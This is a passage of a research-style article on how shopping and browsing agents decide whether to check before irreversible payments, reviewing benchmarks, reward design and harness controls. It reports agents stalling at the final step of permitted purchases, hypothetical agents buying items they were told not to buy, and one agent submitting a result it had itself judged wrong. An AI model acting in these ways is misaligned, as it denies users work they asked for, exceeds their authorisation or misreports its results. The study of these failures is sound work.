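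The simulated operator answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent that asked "Are there any other constraints?" learned nothing. This makes the test harsh, since a real dispatcher would probably mention the 10:00 deadline. The test is realistic in how the operator responds to a wrong plan, because Tang and colleagues modelled the operator on 79 sessions with human participants. In those sessions, 43% of replies to a wrong plan rejected it or hinted at a problem without supplying the missing fact. Only 7% of an ordinary simulated user's replies did this, which means that testing with one makes recovering from a mistake look easier than it is.

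Agents could revise a rejected plan twice, which reduced the average loss to between 0.42 and 0.62. An agent gets no second attempt after a non-refundable payment, so the first plans are a better guide than the revised ones to how these agents would handle such a payment.

### Stopping at the last button

On real websites, agents have also shown the opposite fault. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 153 everyday tasks across 144 live sites, including purchases, bookings and job applications. For each task, a person first completed the process and identified the request that would make it final. Agents worked on the live site until they sent that request, which software recorded and blocked before it reached the site.

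Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%. These models date from 2025 and early 2026, so the scores are a poor guide to what current agents can do. The failures are more informative. For six of the eight models, the agent reached the final confirmation step in many failed runs but never submitted the request.

Zhang and colleagues call this "last-mile hesitation". Sonnet 4.6's failed runs were also longer, with a median of 120 tool calls compared with 64 in successful runs. Much of the extra effort went into retrying blocked pages or repeatedly trying to reach the final step, so a longer search would not have helped in those cases. GPT-5.4, by contrast, often gave up early and averaged only 13 tool calls per task.

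ClawBench does not show whether the agents were right to hesitate, because it normally counts a run as a failure if it ends before the agent tries the final step, whether the agent got stuck, refused the task or stopped because it had an unanswered question. The tasks told the agent what to submit, so there was usually little reason to hold back, but a model that has learned to be careful with payments might still do so. The results do show that browsing agents don't always rush to pay. They also show why a test should include requests that the agent ought to complete, as Zhao and colleagues' did, since an agent that never takes the final step would otherwise look perfectly safe.

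### Pages that do not show enough to decide

Sometimes an agent can read everything a site publishes and still not know whether a purchase meets the user's requirements. In *Get In, Decide, Prove*, de Valois-Franklin, Bogdan and colleagues (2026) examined this in a small pilot with four large merchants. They gave each merchant a realistic request with seven requirements, including a fixed budget and a refund or cancellation condition. A requirement counted as settled if the merchant's own pages showed whether the offer met it.

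| Merchant | Requirements settled | Main terms left open |
|---|---|---|
| Airline | 6 of 7 | One page promised penalty-free cancellation within 24 hours, while another said that part of the fare was not refundable |
| Resort | 6 of 7 | The nightly rate included a mandatory charge, but the page did not mention tax |
| Subscription with equipment | 3 of 7 | The pages gave no price for equipment, shipping or tax before the order process |
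| Hotel | 5 of 7 | A nightly fee appeared for some dates but not the requested ones, and the cancellation terms were to follow in the reservation confirmation |

None of the four offers could be confirmed as suitable, but the resort's could be rejected because its cancellation rule was clear and did not meet the user's condition. An agent that is short of time can decline an offer as soon as one requirement fails, though it must confirm every requirement before it pays.

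The pilot is a demonstration and does not estimate how common such gaps are. One AI system rated the evidence from a single visit to each merchant, and the assessment stopped before checkout, where a site may still show the full price. An agent should therefore continue into the checkout and look again before it pays. The hotel's cancellation terms are harder to check. If they appear only in the confirmation, the agent can learn them only by booking or by asking the hotel.

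A merchant may also block the agent altogether. Three of the four blocked automated visitors that identified themselves, although a browser assistant working with a person present could read the same pages. In a wider survey of 555 sites, de Valois-Franklin and colleagues found that 19% of home pages, and 43% of those belonging to 35 travel companies, were unreadable to both kinds of self-identified automated visitor they tried. If the hotel in Ghent blocked the agent, the agent's only evidence might be a booking site's description, "ideal for drivers". The agent would then lack evidence because of the hotel site's rules, not because it had rushed, but it would still be wrong to pay without asking the user.

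### Who pays for a mistaken purchase

Whether the user can undo a purchase also depends on refund and liability rules. According to KSL's *Your AI can shop for you*, US rules let cardholders dispute unauthorised charges and certain billing errors, but banks warn that users who authorise an agent to shop may have to pay if it misunderstands them. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?*, whose main source is a technology executive, compares authorising an agent to lending someone a credit card. It reports that American Express is currently the only card provider that protects customers against incorrect purchases by AI.

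If the card company refunded the €128 price of the non-refundable room in Ghent, a mistake would cost the user €72 instead of €200. At 80% confidence, a decisive look would then be worth 0.2 × 72 = €14.40 instead of €40, still well above its €1 cost. But an agent should pay without looking once it was more than about 98.6% sure, compared with 99.5% before. The refund would move €128 of the loss to the card company or the hotel, not eliminate it, so an agent that considered only its user's money would check too little when everyone's losses are counted.

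Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, gives the hypothetical example of an agent that books non-refundable flights for the wrong weekend. The user authorised the agent to spend the money and the airline supplied what the agent ordered, so the loss involves neither fraud nor non-delivery. Wagman, who runs an AI company, argues that there is no rule yet for whether the user, the agent's provider, the merchant or someone else should bear it. In another hypothetical example, from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user asks an agent to find a shirt but not to buy it, and the agent buys it anyway. The shop, the agent's provider and the payment service may all have accurate records, but none of those records links the charge to the user's instruction. These examples show how a claim could fail, but they don't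 show how often agents make such purchases.

The missing link also matters to banks, which may see what an agent spent without seeing what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Companies have responded by restricting agents. OpenAI's ChatGPT Wallet, launched in November 2026, requires the user to approve every purchase. PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Stops AI Agents From Using Customer Credit Cards* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase blocks agents from shopping with card details that customers have given them.

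Whether a mistaken payment can be recovered depends on the user's card, the merchant's terms and what the user can prove afterwards. An agent can't find all of this on the payment page. If it doesn't know whether a mistake could be refunded, it should treat the payment as irreversible when deciding whether to check again before paying.

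## Whether training rewards finishing over checking

Some agents may act on thin evidence because their training rewarded it. Under an outcome reward, a run that ends in the right purchase scores the same whether the agent checked the hotel or guessed, and some training methods also favour short runs. The arithmetic suggests that reinforcement learning can teach agents either to finish without checking or to check first, depending on the conditions, and experiments on search agents have found both.

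### How a reward can leave out a €200 loss

Suppose the agent in Ghent is 80% sure that a room is suitable, and that one more step, such as comparing it with a second hotel, would raise its chance of booking a suitable room to 84%. In training, a success scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Discounting, a common way to favour quick solutions, multiplies the score by 0.95 for each further step. Booking now scores 0.80 on average and checking first scores 0.95 × 0.84 = 0.798, so an agent that maximises this score books at once.

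At the non-refundable rate, with the same €50 gain and €200 loss as before, booking now is worth €0 to the user. Looking first is worth 0.84 × 50 − 0.16 × 200 = €10, minus about €1 for the look. The training score doesn't include the loss, so the agent books now to save a step, which leaves the user about €9 worse off on average than looking first.

With this discount, an agent that is 80% sure benefits from a look only if the look raises its chance of success by more than 4.2 percentage points. Each point is worth €2.50 to the user, so a gain of 0.4 points would cover the cost. An agent that is more than 95% sure would never look, because even a certain success scores only 0.95 one step later. For the user, a look that would settle the question about the non-refundable rate is worth taking until the agent is 99.5% sure. The score is the same for both rates, so training gives the agent no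 reason to be more careful with the one it can't cancel.

Removing the discount would solve only part of the problem. Suppose the agent can book this hotel or none, and opens the details page first. If the page lists parking, the agent books and scores 1. If it doesn't, the agent declines and scores 0, the same as if it had booked the wrong room. The average score is 0.80 whether or not the agent opens the page, although opening it is worth €40 to the user. A right-or-wrong reward gives credit for a check only if it leads to a success, so the agent earns nothing for avoiding a mistake.

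### Why declining never scores best

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum, et al., 2025) proves a general version of this point. It defines a binary grader as one that scores every response 0 or 1 and every abstention, such as "I don't know", 0. If a model thinks an answer has any chance of being right, its expected score for giving that answer is above 0, so some guess always beats abstaining, whatever the model believes about the correct answer. The result also covers models that can search, since a guess is still the best response when the search fails. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine graded answers this way.

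The proof is about scores and does not show that training on such scores makes models guess. Kalai and colleagues support that further claim with an argument and a comparison to students who bluff in exams. The claim is plausible, but training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, and developers also train models on other goals.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold *t* in the instructions and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects to score

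*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is above 0 only if *p* is greater than *t*. (At *t* = 0.75 the deduction is 3 points, although the paper prints 2.)

This scheme can represent the stakes in Ghent. At the non-refundable rate, the loss is four times the gain, so the deduction is 4 and the threshold is 80%. Booking at 80% confidence then scores 0. Taking the look that raises the chance to 84% scores 0.95 × (0.84 − 0.16 × 4) = 0.19, and opening the details page before deciding scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76. The agent should now look first, even with the discount. At the refundable rate, where a mistake costs €5, the deduction is only 0.1 and the threshold is about 9%.

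A training reward would therefore need different penalties for different purchases. Kalai and colleagues consider it impractical to match penalties to real harm, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users, so they settle for explicit thresholds that may be arbitrary. Their objection is weaker for purchases than for most questions, because the price and the cancellation terms give a rough estimate of the loss.

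### What happens when searching is free

Without a discount or other penalty for steps, an outcome reward favours searching too long. A look that raises the chance of success from 99% to 99.1% raises the expected score, so the agent should keep looking until the harness stops it, even though the user would rather have the booking. Whether an outcome reward favours haste or endless search thus depends on how much training penalizes each step. An agent may even learn both faults, searching until its step budget is nearly gone and then paying for a booking on a guess because declining scores 0.

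Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SAAS*, observed this kind of over-search when they used an outcome reward to train an agent to answer questions. By the 50th training step, the agent searched in almost every run, including on questions it could have answered from memory. The share of searches it made after it had enough evidence kept rising and approached 50%.

Tang and colleagues then tried a fixed penalty for searching. The number of searches fell sharply, accuracy dropped below that of the agent trained without a penalty, and training collapsed at around step 250. They conclude that the agent had learned to avoid searches it needed. The right amount of searching also changed as the model learned. The share of questions it could answer without searching rose from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, so a penalty set at the start would soon have been out of date.

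Their method, SAAS, adjusts the penalty to each question. The model attempts the question several times with search and several times without. If at least two attempts without search succeed, SAAS treats the question as needing no search and penalises every search. If only attempts with search succeed, it penalises only searches beyond the fewest used in any correct attempt. It applies no penalty in unclear cases. The penalty applies only to fully correct answers, and only after the agent has stopped improving under the plain outcome reward.

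The table gives averages over seven sets of questions for agents based on Qwen2.5-7B. HiPRAG's training also rewards individual search steps.

| Agent | Accuracy | Searches per question | Redundant searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 (outcome reward) | 42.9% | 1.25 | 18.9% |
| HiPRAG | 49.8% | 2.19 | 19.5% |
| SAAS | 48.7% | 0.97 | 6.3% |

SAAS came close to HiPRAG's accuracy with fewer than half as many searches, but not on every dataset. On Natural Questions, a collection of real search-engine queries, SAAS scored 47.8% and HiPRAG scored 56.0%. Search-R1, which was trained with an outcome reward, averaged little more than one search per question, so such rewards do not always lead to extreme over-search.

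Using the smallest successful number of searches as the standard works well against over-search in question answering, but it could teach premature commitment when the agent has to make a payment. Suppose the agent attempts the Ghent booking eight times, and in one attempt it pays on the basis of "ideal for drivers", without opening the details page, and happens to be right. That attempt sets the standard, and training then penalises every successful attempt in which the agent opened the details page.

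### Skipped searches and repeated ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a less one-sided result in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, using the same two sizes of Qwen2.5 model and the same sources of training questions. They gave a reward of 1 if the answer exactly matched a reference answer, then looked for three faults: answering without any search, repeating a query word for word, and making an invalid search, such as an empty one. The smaller, 3-billion-parameter model showed at least one of these faults in 23.4% of its runs.

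Runs with a fault were much less successful. The smaller model answered correctly in 19.8% of runs with a fault and 52.0% of runs without one, and the 7-billion-parameter model did so in 17.4% and 56.9%. The faults may not have caused the whole difference, because hard questions may lead an agent both to repeat itself and to fail. They also explain only some of the failed searches, since two-thirds of the runs in which the smaller model did not retrieve the correct answer had none of the three faults.

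Wang and colleagues split training into two stages to improve the agent's searching. In the first, the agent scored 1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in its search results, regardless of what it then wrote. In the second, it was scored only on its final answer. The results are for the smaller model.

| Training | Runs with a fault | Correct answer in the results | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
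| Outcome reward only | 23.4% | 59.5% | 36.0% |
| After the first stage | 14.6% | 62.6% | 29.2% |
| After the second stage | 7.0% | 64.5% | 40.3% |

In the first stage, which rewarded the search, the agent kept getting better at retrieving the answer, but its own answers became abruptly worse after about 50 training steps. When Wang and colleagues started the second stage after this drop, the agent took much longer to recover. Adding a penalty of 0.2 for faulty runs to the first stage made the agent's behaviour more stable but lowered its average score over the seven sets of questions from 36.3% to 34.7%.

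The two studies also disagree about whether answering without a search is a fault. Wang and colleagues count it as deficient, while Tang and colleagues encourage it when the model knows the answer. Wang and colleagues' view is safer for a hotel booking, since a model's memory of a hotel can be out of date. Outcome rewards leave the amount of searching poorly controlled, but neither study supports the simple claim that they make agents hasty. This fits SeekBench's finding that trained agents gave fewer unsupported answers than their base model but more often failed to answer when they had good evidence.

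### The length of runs in training

Even without an explicit discount, a limit on the number of steps can favour haste, because a run that exceeds it scores 0. In *Thinking vs. Doing*, Shen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested how this limit affects agents that operate websites. They gave each run of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. They then discarded the unsuccessful runs and trained the model to imitate the successful ones.

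Before training, the agent already tended to finish too soon. When Shen and colleagues asked it to reconsider each time it declared a task complete, it changed its action about a quarter of the time, and its success rate rose from about 23% to at least 28%. They measured this on only 62 WebArena tasks, so the gain is about three tasks.

They then trained agents with limits of 5, 10 and 20 steps. Under the five-step limit, the agent could never finish a task that took eight steps, so it was trained only on quick solutions. It learned fast at first and then got worse, and it often stopped prematurely in tests that allowed 30 steps. Under the 20-step limit, the agent imitated every action in a successful run, including the useless ones, so it initially learned to click random links and go back. It improved much more slowly but did better than the others on complex sites.

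Shen and colleagues therefore raised the limit during training, from 10 steps in the first round to 20 in the second and 30 from the third onwards. They compared this schedule with fixed limits on two large sets of tasks.

| Training | WebVoyager (427 tasks) | WebArena (812 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 55.8% | 18.3% |
| At most 10 steps | 59.1% | 23.8% |
| At most 30 steps | 45.2% | 19.0% |
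| Limit rising from 10 to 30 | 64.8% | 26.1% |

In the WebVoyager experiment, the agent limited to 10 steps used fewer and fewer steps as training went on. The agent allowed 30 steps from the start began exploring aimlessly and ended up worse than the untrained model. When the limit rose during training, runs first became shorter and then longer again. The reward was the same in all three cases, so the step limit determined whether the agents learned to finish quickly or explore aimlessly.

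The best schedule did not remove either fault. On Amazon, the agent with the rising limit succeeded on 48.3% of tasks, compared with 74.1% for the agent limited to 10 steps, partly because it left the site to search elsewhere instead of using Amazon's filters. In another run, it had to find a software project created in 2022 and found one from 2021. It wrote that the project "doesn't meet the criteria" and submitted it anyway. A right-or-wrong reward gives a wrong answer the same score as an admission of failure, but a single run can't show that the reward caused the agent to submit the project.

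These success rates are no longer the best for open agents. Yang and colleagues have since reached 74.1% on WebVoyager with a model a third of the size, although the comparison is inexact because the websites have changed. Commercial agents were already ahead in 2025, when Shen and colleagues listed scores of 87.0% for OpenAI's agent on WebVoyager and 61.7% for IBM's on WebArena. The result about run length may still apply to newer agents, but it comes from one model and one simple training method.

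### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

InForage is the most direct attempt to build foraging theory into a reward. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Scent of Knowledge*, score each run as

*R* = *β*^max(0, *T* − 2) × (outcome + *α* × coverage),

where *T* is the number of steps and coverage is the share of the required sources that the agent found. Both *α* and *β* lie between 0 and 1, so the agent earns something for good evidence even if its answer is wrong, and loses a fraction of its score for every step after the second.

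In the Ghent example, this could reverse the decision to pay at once. Suppose *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.95, and the required sources are the booking site's listing and the hotel's details page. Paying after reading only the listing scores 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.05. If opening the details page raises the chance of success to 84%, doing so first scores 0.95 × (0.84 + 0.5) = 1.27. The agent should therefore open the page, but only because someone listed it as required in advance. A check nobody thought of, such as whether the garage is high enough for the user's van, would still earn no coverage credit and would reduce the score by 5%.

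To make their lists, Qian and Liu recorded how people browsed from one fact to the next in 500 cases, then had GPT-4o generate 20,000 similar ones. InForage, built on a 3-billion-parameter model, answered an average of 41.0% of questions correctly across eight sets, compared with 35.6% for the best version of Search-R1. One of these sets was Qian and Liu's own, and only InForage had trained on questions of that kind. Without that set, the lead shrinks from 5.4 points to 4.1, and the additional training data may account for some of the rest.

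Removing the coverage reward lowered accuracy on all eight sets of questions. Removing the penalty for steps also lowered accuracy on every set except Qian and Liu's own, which required several facts from recent web pages and was the closest of the eight to a browsing agent's work. Qian and Liu suggest that complex tasks may need longer searches. If so, a penalty that suits simple questions would make an agent stop too early on harder ones.

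### Instructions that disappear during training

In *Adaptive Information Control for Search-Augmented LLM Reasoning*, Xiong, Gungordu and colleagues (2026) correct an agent's stopping decisions during training. Their software scores each search by how new the information is and how much it helps towards the correct answer. If several searches in a row score poorly, the software inserts the message "Stop searching". If the agent tries to answer when recent searches were useful but its confidence in the correct answer is still low, the software inserts an instruction to search once more. These messages become rarer as training continues and then stop, so that the finished agent works without them.

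The method also controls how much the agent reads. Each result first shows only a title and an opening sentence, and the agent can open the full passage. With both controls, the 3-billion-parameter agent averaged 41.1% over seven sets of questions, compared with 32.5% for Search-R1. It averaged 38.0% without the messages about when to stop and 36.4% without the control over reading. Xiong and colleagues report a 9.4-point lead for the 7-billion-parameter agent, but the lead is about half that over the stronger of the two Search-R1 versions they list.

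The smaller agent learned to adjust how much it searched to suit the question. Compared with a version trained without the controls, it searched less on Natural Questions (1.6 searches per question instead of 2.0) and more on HotpotQA, where each question needs two facts (2.4 instead of 1.8). Xiong and colleagues then changed its stopping point to test whether it had chosen a good place to stop.

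| Accuracy | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agent stops when it chooses | 53.3% | 40.2% |
| One additional search | 51.8% | 38.1% |
| Last search removed | 40.1% | 29.4% |

This is better evidence about stopping than a count of searches. The last search was often necessary, and an additional one did not help on average. The small loss from the additional search may come partly from interrupting the agent. The average can also hide runs in which the search would have corrected a mistake. A few such runs make little difference in question answering, but for non-refundable bookings with the same stakes as the Ghent booking, preventing one mistake is worth as much as four successful bookings.

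The main version of the method needs the correct answer during training to decide when the agent should continue. A version that relies on changes in the model's own beliefs also beat Search-R1, which matters for tasks without an answer key. Xiong and colleagues did not study high-stakes uses.

### Learning to stop from pairs of examples

*CaRT* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2025) teaches the stopping decision separately from the search. Its objective, as in the Ghent example, is to maximise the reward at the moment of stopping, multiplied by a discount for each earlier step. To train for this, the researchers collected simulated conversations between doctors and patients and had a separate model attempt a diagnosis after every answer.

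They looked for moments when a single answer raised the diagnostic model's success rate by at least 50%, where the correct decision was to stop. For each one, they made a second conversation by replacing only the last question and answer with a pair that left the success rate below 30%, where the correct decision was to continue. Both conversations were equally long, so the model could not tell them apart by counting turns. GPT-4o also wrote an explanation of each decision for the model to learn from.

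As intended, a model trained on the pairs mostly stopped after the informative answers, whereas one trained on ordinary examples became more likely to stop as a conversation went on, whatever the patient had said. CaRT also led to more correct diagnoses than asking a fixed number of questions, though its advantage was smaller on skin conditions, which its training did not include. The explanations made the model's decisions change more smoothly over a conversation, but they lowered its accuracy from 84.9% to 66.3% at telling the paired conversations apart.

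Liu and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning after this training, with a reward of +1 for a correct decision to stop or continue and −1 for a wrong one. The resulting agent performed well but tended to have longer conversations. The reward did not penalize questions, and stopping counted as correct once the diagnosis had at least an even chance of being right.

That threshold would be far too low for a non-refundable room, where booking at 50% confidence has an expected value of 0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 200 = −€75. The method allows a stricter threshold. For example, a developer could pair a run in which the details page lists parking with one in which it lists only a gym, and label the first "pay" and the second "keep looking". Liu and colleagues tested CaRT only on medical conversations and mathematics problems, so nobody has shown that this works for browsing.

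### Giving credit for "I don't know"

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) varied the reward for abstaining instead. A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1, and "I don't know" scored *r*. The expected score for answering with confidence *p* is *p* − (1 − *p*). This is higher than *r* only if *p* is above (1 + *r*)/2, so the model should answer only above that threshold. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options, plus the option to abstain. The last two columns give the percentages of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

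| *r* | Confidence needed to answer | Qwen3-4B | Granite 3.3 2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 61 / 39 / 0 | 49 / 51 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 60 / 33 / 7 | 46 / 46 / 7 |
| 0 | 50% | 56 / 27 / 16 | 15 / 6 / 78 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 48 / 10 / 41 | 0 / 0 / 100 |

The results follow the formula surprisingly well. At *r* = −0.5, even a random guess among four options is good enough, and neither model abstained. At *r* = 0.3, Granite always abstained. It had answered 46.8% of questions correctly before training, so if it couldn't predict which of its answers would be correct, always abstaining would maximize its expected reward. But the test had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little.

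Qwen's result at *r* = 0.3 shows why the right amount of caution depends on the stakes. Before training, with no option to abstain, it answered 67.5% of questions correctly and 32.5% wrongly. Training cut the wrong answers to 10.3% but reduced the correct ones to 48.0%. If each answer were a hotel booking that gained €50 if correct and lost €200 if wrong, the original model would lose an average of €31.25 per question and the trained one would gain €3.40. If a wrong booking lost only €5, the original would gain about €32 and the trained one about €23.50.

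An abstention reward can work only if the model sometimes abstains during training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite output "I don't know" in 0.03% of cases before training, so there was almost nothing to reward, and after training with *r* = −0.25 it never abstained. Jha and colleagues got it to abstain by first training it on examples in which "I don't know" replaced a random 30% of the correct answers. A reward for stopping before payment could fail in the same way if a browsing agent always pays at the end of a booking task.

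None of these models could search, so the experiment tested refusing to answer rather than checking. If an agent can both search and abstain, a penalty for mistakes makes checking more valuable, but a large reward for abstaining can make it more attractive than opening another page.

### From quiz answers to payments

For question answering, there is good evidence that outcome rewards alone leave small models with poor search habits, and that those habits depend on how heavily training penalizes each search. Most of this evidence comes from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, many of them tested on the same few sets of questions about Wikipedia. Shen and colleagues extend part of the result to websites. None of these studies measured whether an agent checked before an irreversible action, or used a reward that depended on how much the user would lose from a mistake.

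The claim that training makes agents pay too early is therefore an inference. If every failure earns a reward of 0, a check that only prevents a bad purchase earns no credit. It is less certain that agents learn to skip such checks, because developers can teach caution in other ways. The newest Claude and GPT models opened both reservations in every run when a search reported two matches, so their training, whatever it rewarded, did not prevent them from checking in that situation.

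The published training of one browsing agent contains the incentives that the argument describes. Yang and colleagues' reward would give 0 both to a run that bought the wrong item and to one that stopped to say it could not confirm the parking. Before reinforcement learning, they also trained the model on a larger model's successful runs, keeping only the shortest when several attempts at a task had succeeded. This selection would tend to drop a successful attempt that opened a details page if another succeeded without doing so.

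Companies publish little about how they train the agents that most people use, so it is unclear how far this applies to them. Yang and colleagues describe closed data and training methods as a barrier to research, and they list earlier agents, such as UI-TARS-2, whose developers did not release the model, data or code. A commercial developer may already penalise unwanted purchases heavily, or may reward only completed tasks. A direct test would be to train two copies of an agent on the same simulated bookings, scoring a wrong non-refundable payment as 0 for one copy and −4 for the other, and count how often each opens the details page before paying.

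## Ways to make agents look before they act

Only a model's developer can change its training rewards, but anyone who runs an agent can change the harness. A harness can end a useless search, as the enforced stopping rule did, or delay a payment until the agent has looked further or asked the user. It can allow the payment based on a list of required evidence, an estimate of the value of asking another question, a rating of how serious the action is, or the user's approval. Better tools, such as a lookup that lists every match, help by changing what the agent sees.

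### Holding an action until the evidence is in

A coding agent commits when it edits a program or submits its finished change. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Premature Commitment in Coding Agents with an Evidence-Conditioned Execution Layer*, argue that these agents often edit before looking at enough of the program, such as the functions that rely on the one they are changing. Their remedy, ECLoop, is software that sits between the agent and the files.

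Before the run, ECLoop has a language model read the bug report and an outline of the program, then list what the agent should observe before each kind of commitment. ECLoop keeps only the items that it can check against the trajectory. Some items become specific only later, because which callers matter depends on the function the agent proposes to edit. During the run, fixed rules tick off each item when the trajectory shows that the agent has viewed the right code or run the right test, regardless of what the agent claims to have done.

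The agent can read and search freely, and it always sees which items are still open. If it proposes an edit too early, ECLoop holds the edit and lists the missing evidence. After three holds on the same target, ECLoop lets the edit through and records what was missing.

Xu and colleagues tested ECLoop on 500 real software bugs with two models in two harnesses.

| Harness and model | Solved without ECLoop | Solved with ECLoop | Bugs gained / lost | Change in tokens |
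|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-swe-agent, GPT-5-mini | 56.2% | 68.0% | 68 / 9 | −12.1% |
| mini-swe-agent, MiniMax M2.5 | 75.8% | 80.6% | 33 / 9 | −6.2% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5-mini | 40.4% | 50.8% | 68 / 16 | −5.4% |
| Codex CLI, MiniMax M2.5 | 74.8% | 79.8% | 35 / 10 | −1.4% |

The agents used fewer tokens despite the additional checks, probably because they spent less time pursuing bad edits. Having the model review its own finished change up to three times lowered the success rate by 1.4 to 1.8 points.

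Part of the gain could come from the list, which directs the agent to relevant code even if the harness never holds an action. On a sample of 100 bugs, GPT-5-mini solved 68 with the full system, 63 when it couldn't see the list, and 58 when it could see the list but ECLoop held no actions. It also solved 58 when a prose summary replaced the structured list. Holding actions seems to matter more than displaying the list, though with so few bugs the difference between 63 and 58 could be chance.

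ECLoop's last step, letting a held edit through once it reaches a limit, is a poor fit for payments. According to Xu and colleagues, the few bugs that the agents lost were mostly cases in which an agent kept proposing the same edit until it reached that limit. A reviewer can still reject a bad edit, but nobody can reverse a non-refundable payment, so a booking harness should ask the user after the third hold instead of letting the payment through.

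ECLoop also checks only that the agent has seen something, and the agent may still misread it. Applying the method to the web would take further work, because websites don't show how their pages depend on each other as clearly as a program's structure shows how its functions do. In a hotel booking task, for example, the harness would need its own way to recognise the details page of the hotel in the basket.

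### Agents that settle for less

An agent that can't get past a gate may give up too easily. *PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) studied this with agents that check records against an organisation's requirements. In its example, a company accepts a report of a software flaw if it has a description and either a link to a published advisory or both a severity rating and a reviewed advisory. An agent that finds no reviewed advisory may wrongly accept the report, or settle for a weaker conclusion without checking for a link.

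PRIME, their system, fixes the acceptable combinations of evidence, called routes, before the agent checks anything, so that nobody can bend the rules to fit the findings. It records each condition as true, false or unknown. It then has three functions, which Khosravi and Huo could switch on separately:

- The gate refuses any conclusion that lacks a complete route.
- Guidance tells the agent which strong conclusion is still within reach and which checks it needs, and reminds it up to three times if it tries to stop.
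- Completion runs the remaining checks itself after the agent has stopped.

The test of PRIME used 480 tasks built from public records, such as drug recalls and clinical-trial registrations. The agent ran on Qwen2.5-32B and could make up to 20 tool requests. Stronger conclusions score higher, and the maximum score on these tasks was 59.2.

| Agent | Tasks with a false conclusion | Score |
|---|---|---|
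| No requirements shown | 13.0% | 17.9 |
| Requirements and its own findings shown | 26.7% | 38.0 |
| Gate | 0% | 30.1 |
| Gate and guidance | 0% | 45.5 |
| Gate, guidance and completion | 0% | 59.2 |

Showing the agent the requirements made it draw conclusions more readily but less reliably. It reported 67 conclusions even though its own record showed a failed check on every route to them. The gate removed all such errors, but this was guaranteed because the benchmark used the same rules to define a correct conclusion. The more useful finding is that agents with only a gate scored 30.1, about half of what the evidence would have supported, because they stopped before making the checks that would have justified more.

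A booking agent with only a gate before payment could report that it "could not confirm parking" when the details page was one click away. The harness could instead list several conditions, any of which allows payment: the details page lists parking, the hotel confirms it by email, or the user says that parking doesn't matter. If one fails, the agent tries the next.

Evidence on the web is also harder to locate than a field in a record. When each fact could be in any of three fields and the budget covered only the shortest route, the agent scored 51.5 and a script that tried fields in a fixed order scored 40.3. With twice the budget, the script reached 58.5, while the agent fell to 48.8 because it stopped early. An agent is thus good at guessing where to look first, but the harness is better at completing the search.

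The gate helped far less when a model had to judge what a text meant. For example, if the model accepts the slogan "Ideal for drivers" as proof of parking, the gate will open. On 240 tasks that required this kind of judgement, 4.6% of runs with the gate and guidance ended in a false conclusion, and 4.2% without either. The rate fell to 0.8% when a second judgement had to agree with the first, but this added 1.2 model calls per task and slightly lowered the score.

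### Calculating whether to ask

A value-of-information controller weighs the expected benefit of each look against the effort it takes, whereas a fixed list gives every open item equal importance. In the method of Dong and colleagues, the model drafts several questions and estimates how much each would help, using its own probabilities for the user's goals and answers. After subtracting a penalty for asking, it asks the question with the largest gain, or acts if none is worth asking. With five candidate questions and two possible answers each, it has to evaluate ten imagined answers before it asks anything.

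One test was a guessing game in which a correct medical diagnosis was worth ten times as much as correctly naming an animal. In two example games, an agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions to identify an alpaca, although it had the right answer after eight, and would have stopped too soon with a patient and given the wrong diagnosis. The controller stopped early on the alpaca and kept asking about the patient until it had the right diagnosis.

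For Gemini 2.5 Flash, Dong and colleagues compared the controller with the best of many fixed rules, chosen with hindsight for each cost.

| Cost of a question | Best fixed rule | Score of that rule | Score of the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Stop at 90% confidence | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Stop at 90% confidence | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
| 0.10 | Stop at 50% confidence | 2.28 | 1.38 |
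| 0.20 | Never ask | 0 | −0.96 |

As Dong and colleagues had argued, no single threshold suited every cost of asking. But when that cost was high, the controller did worse than never asking. Never asking was one of its options, so with accurate estimates it could not have done worse on average. It must therefore have overestimated what the answers would be worth.

The controller did well at predicting which of three flights a user would choose. With GPT-4.1 and a penalty of 0.01 per question, it scored 0.35, while the best confidence threshold scored 0.22. Its results were mixed in online shopping, the test closest to a browsing agent's work. With a penalty of 0.01, it only matched the best threshold. With a penalty of 0.05, it scored 0.52 after penalties, slightly less than the 0.54 for buying without asking any questions.

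Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, also consider what happens if the user can correct the agent afterwards. Their controller, REVOIR, would handle the booking in Ghent roughly as follows.

1. The model writes several guesses about what the user wants, such as "needs parking at the hotel" or "would accept a public garage nearby", and scores how well each fits the conversation.
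2. It drafts an action and estimates how well the action would serve the user under each guess.
3. It drafts several questions, imagines the user's answers, rescores the guesses after each answer, and estimates how well it could then act.
4. It asks if the value of asking exceeds the value of acting.

The two values are

*V*(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer

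*V*(act) = value of acting now + expected value of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction.

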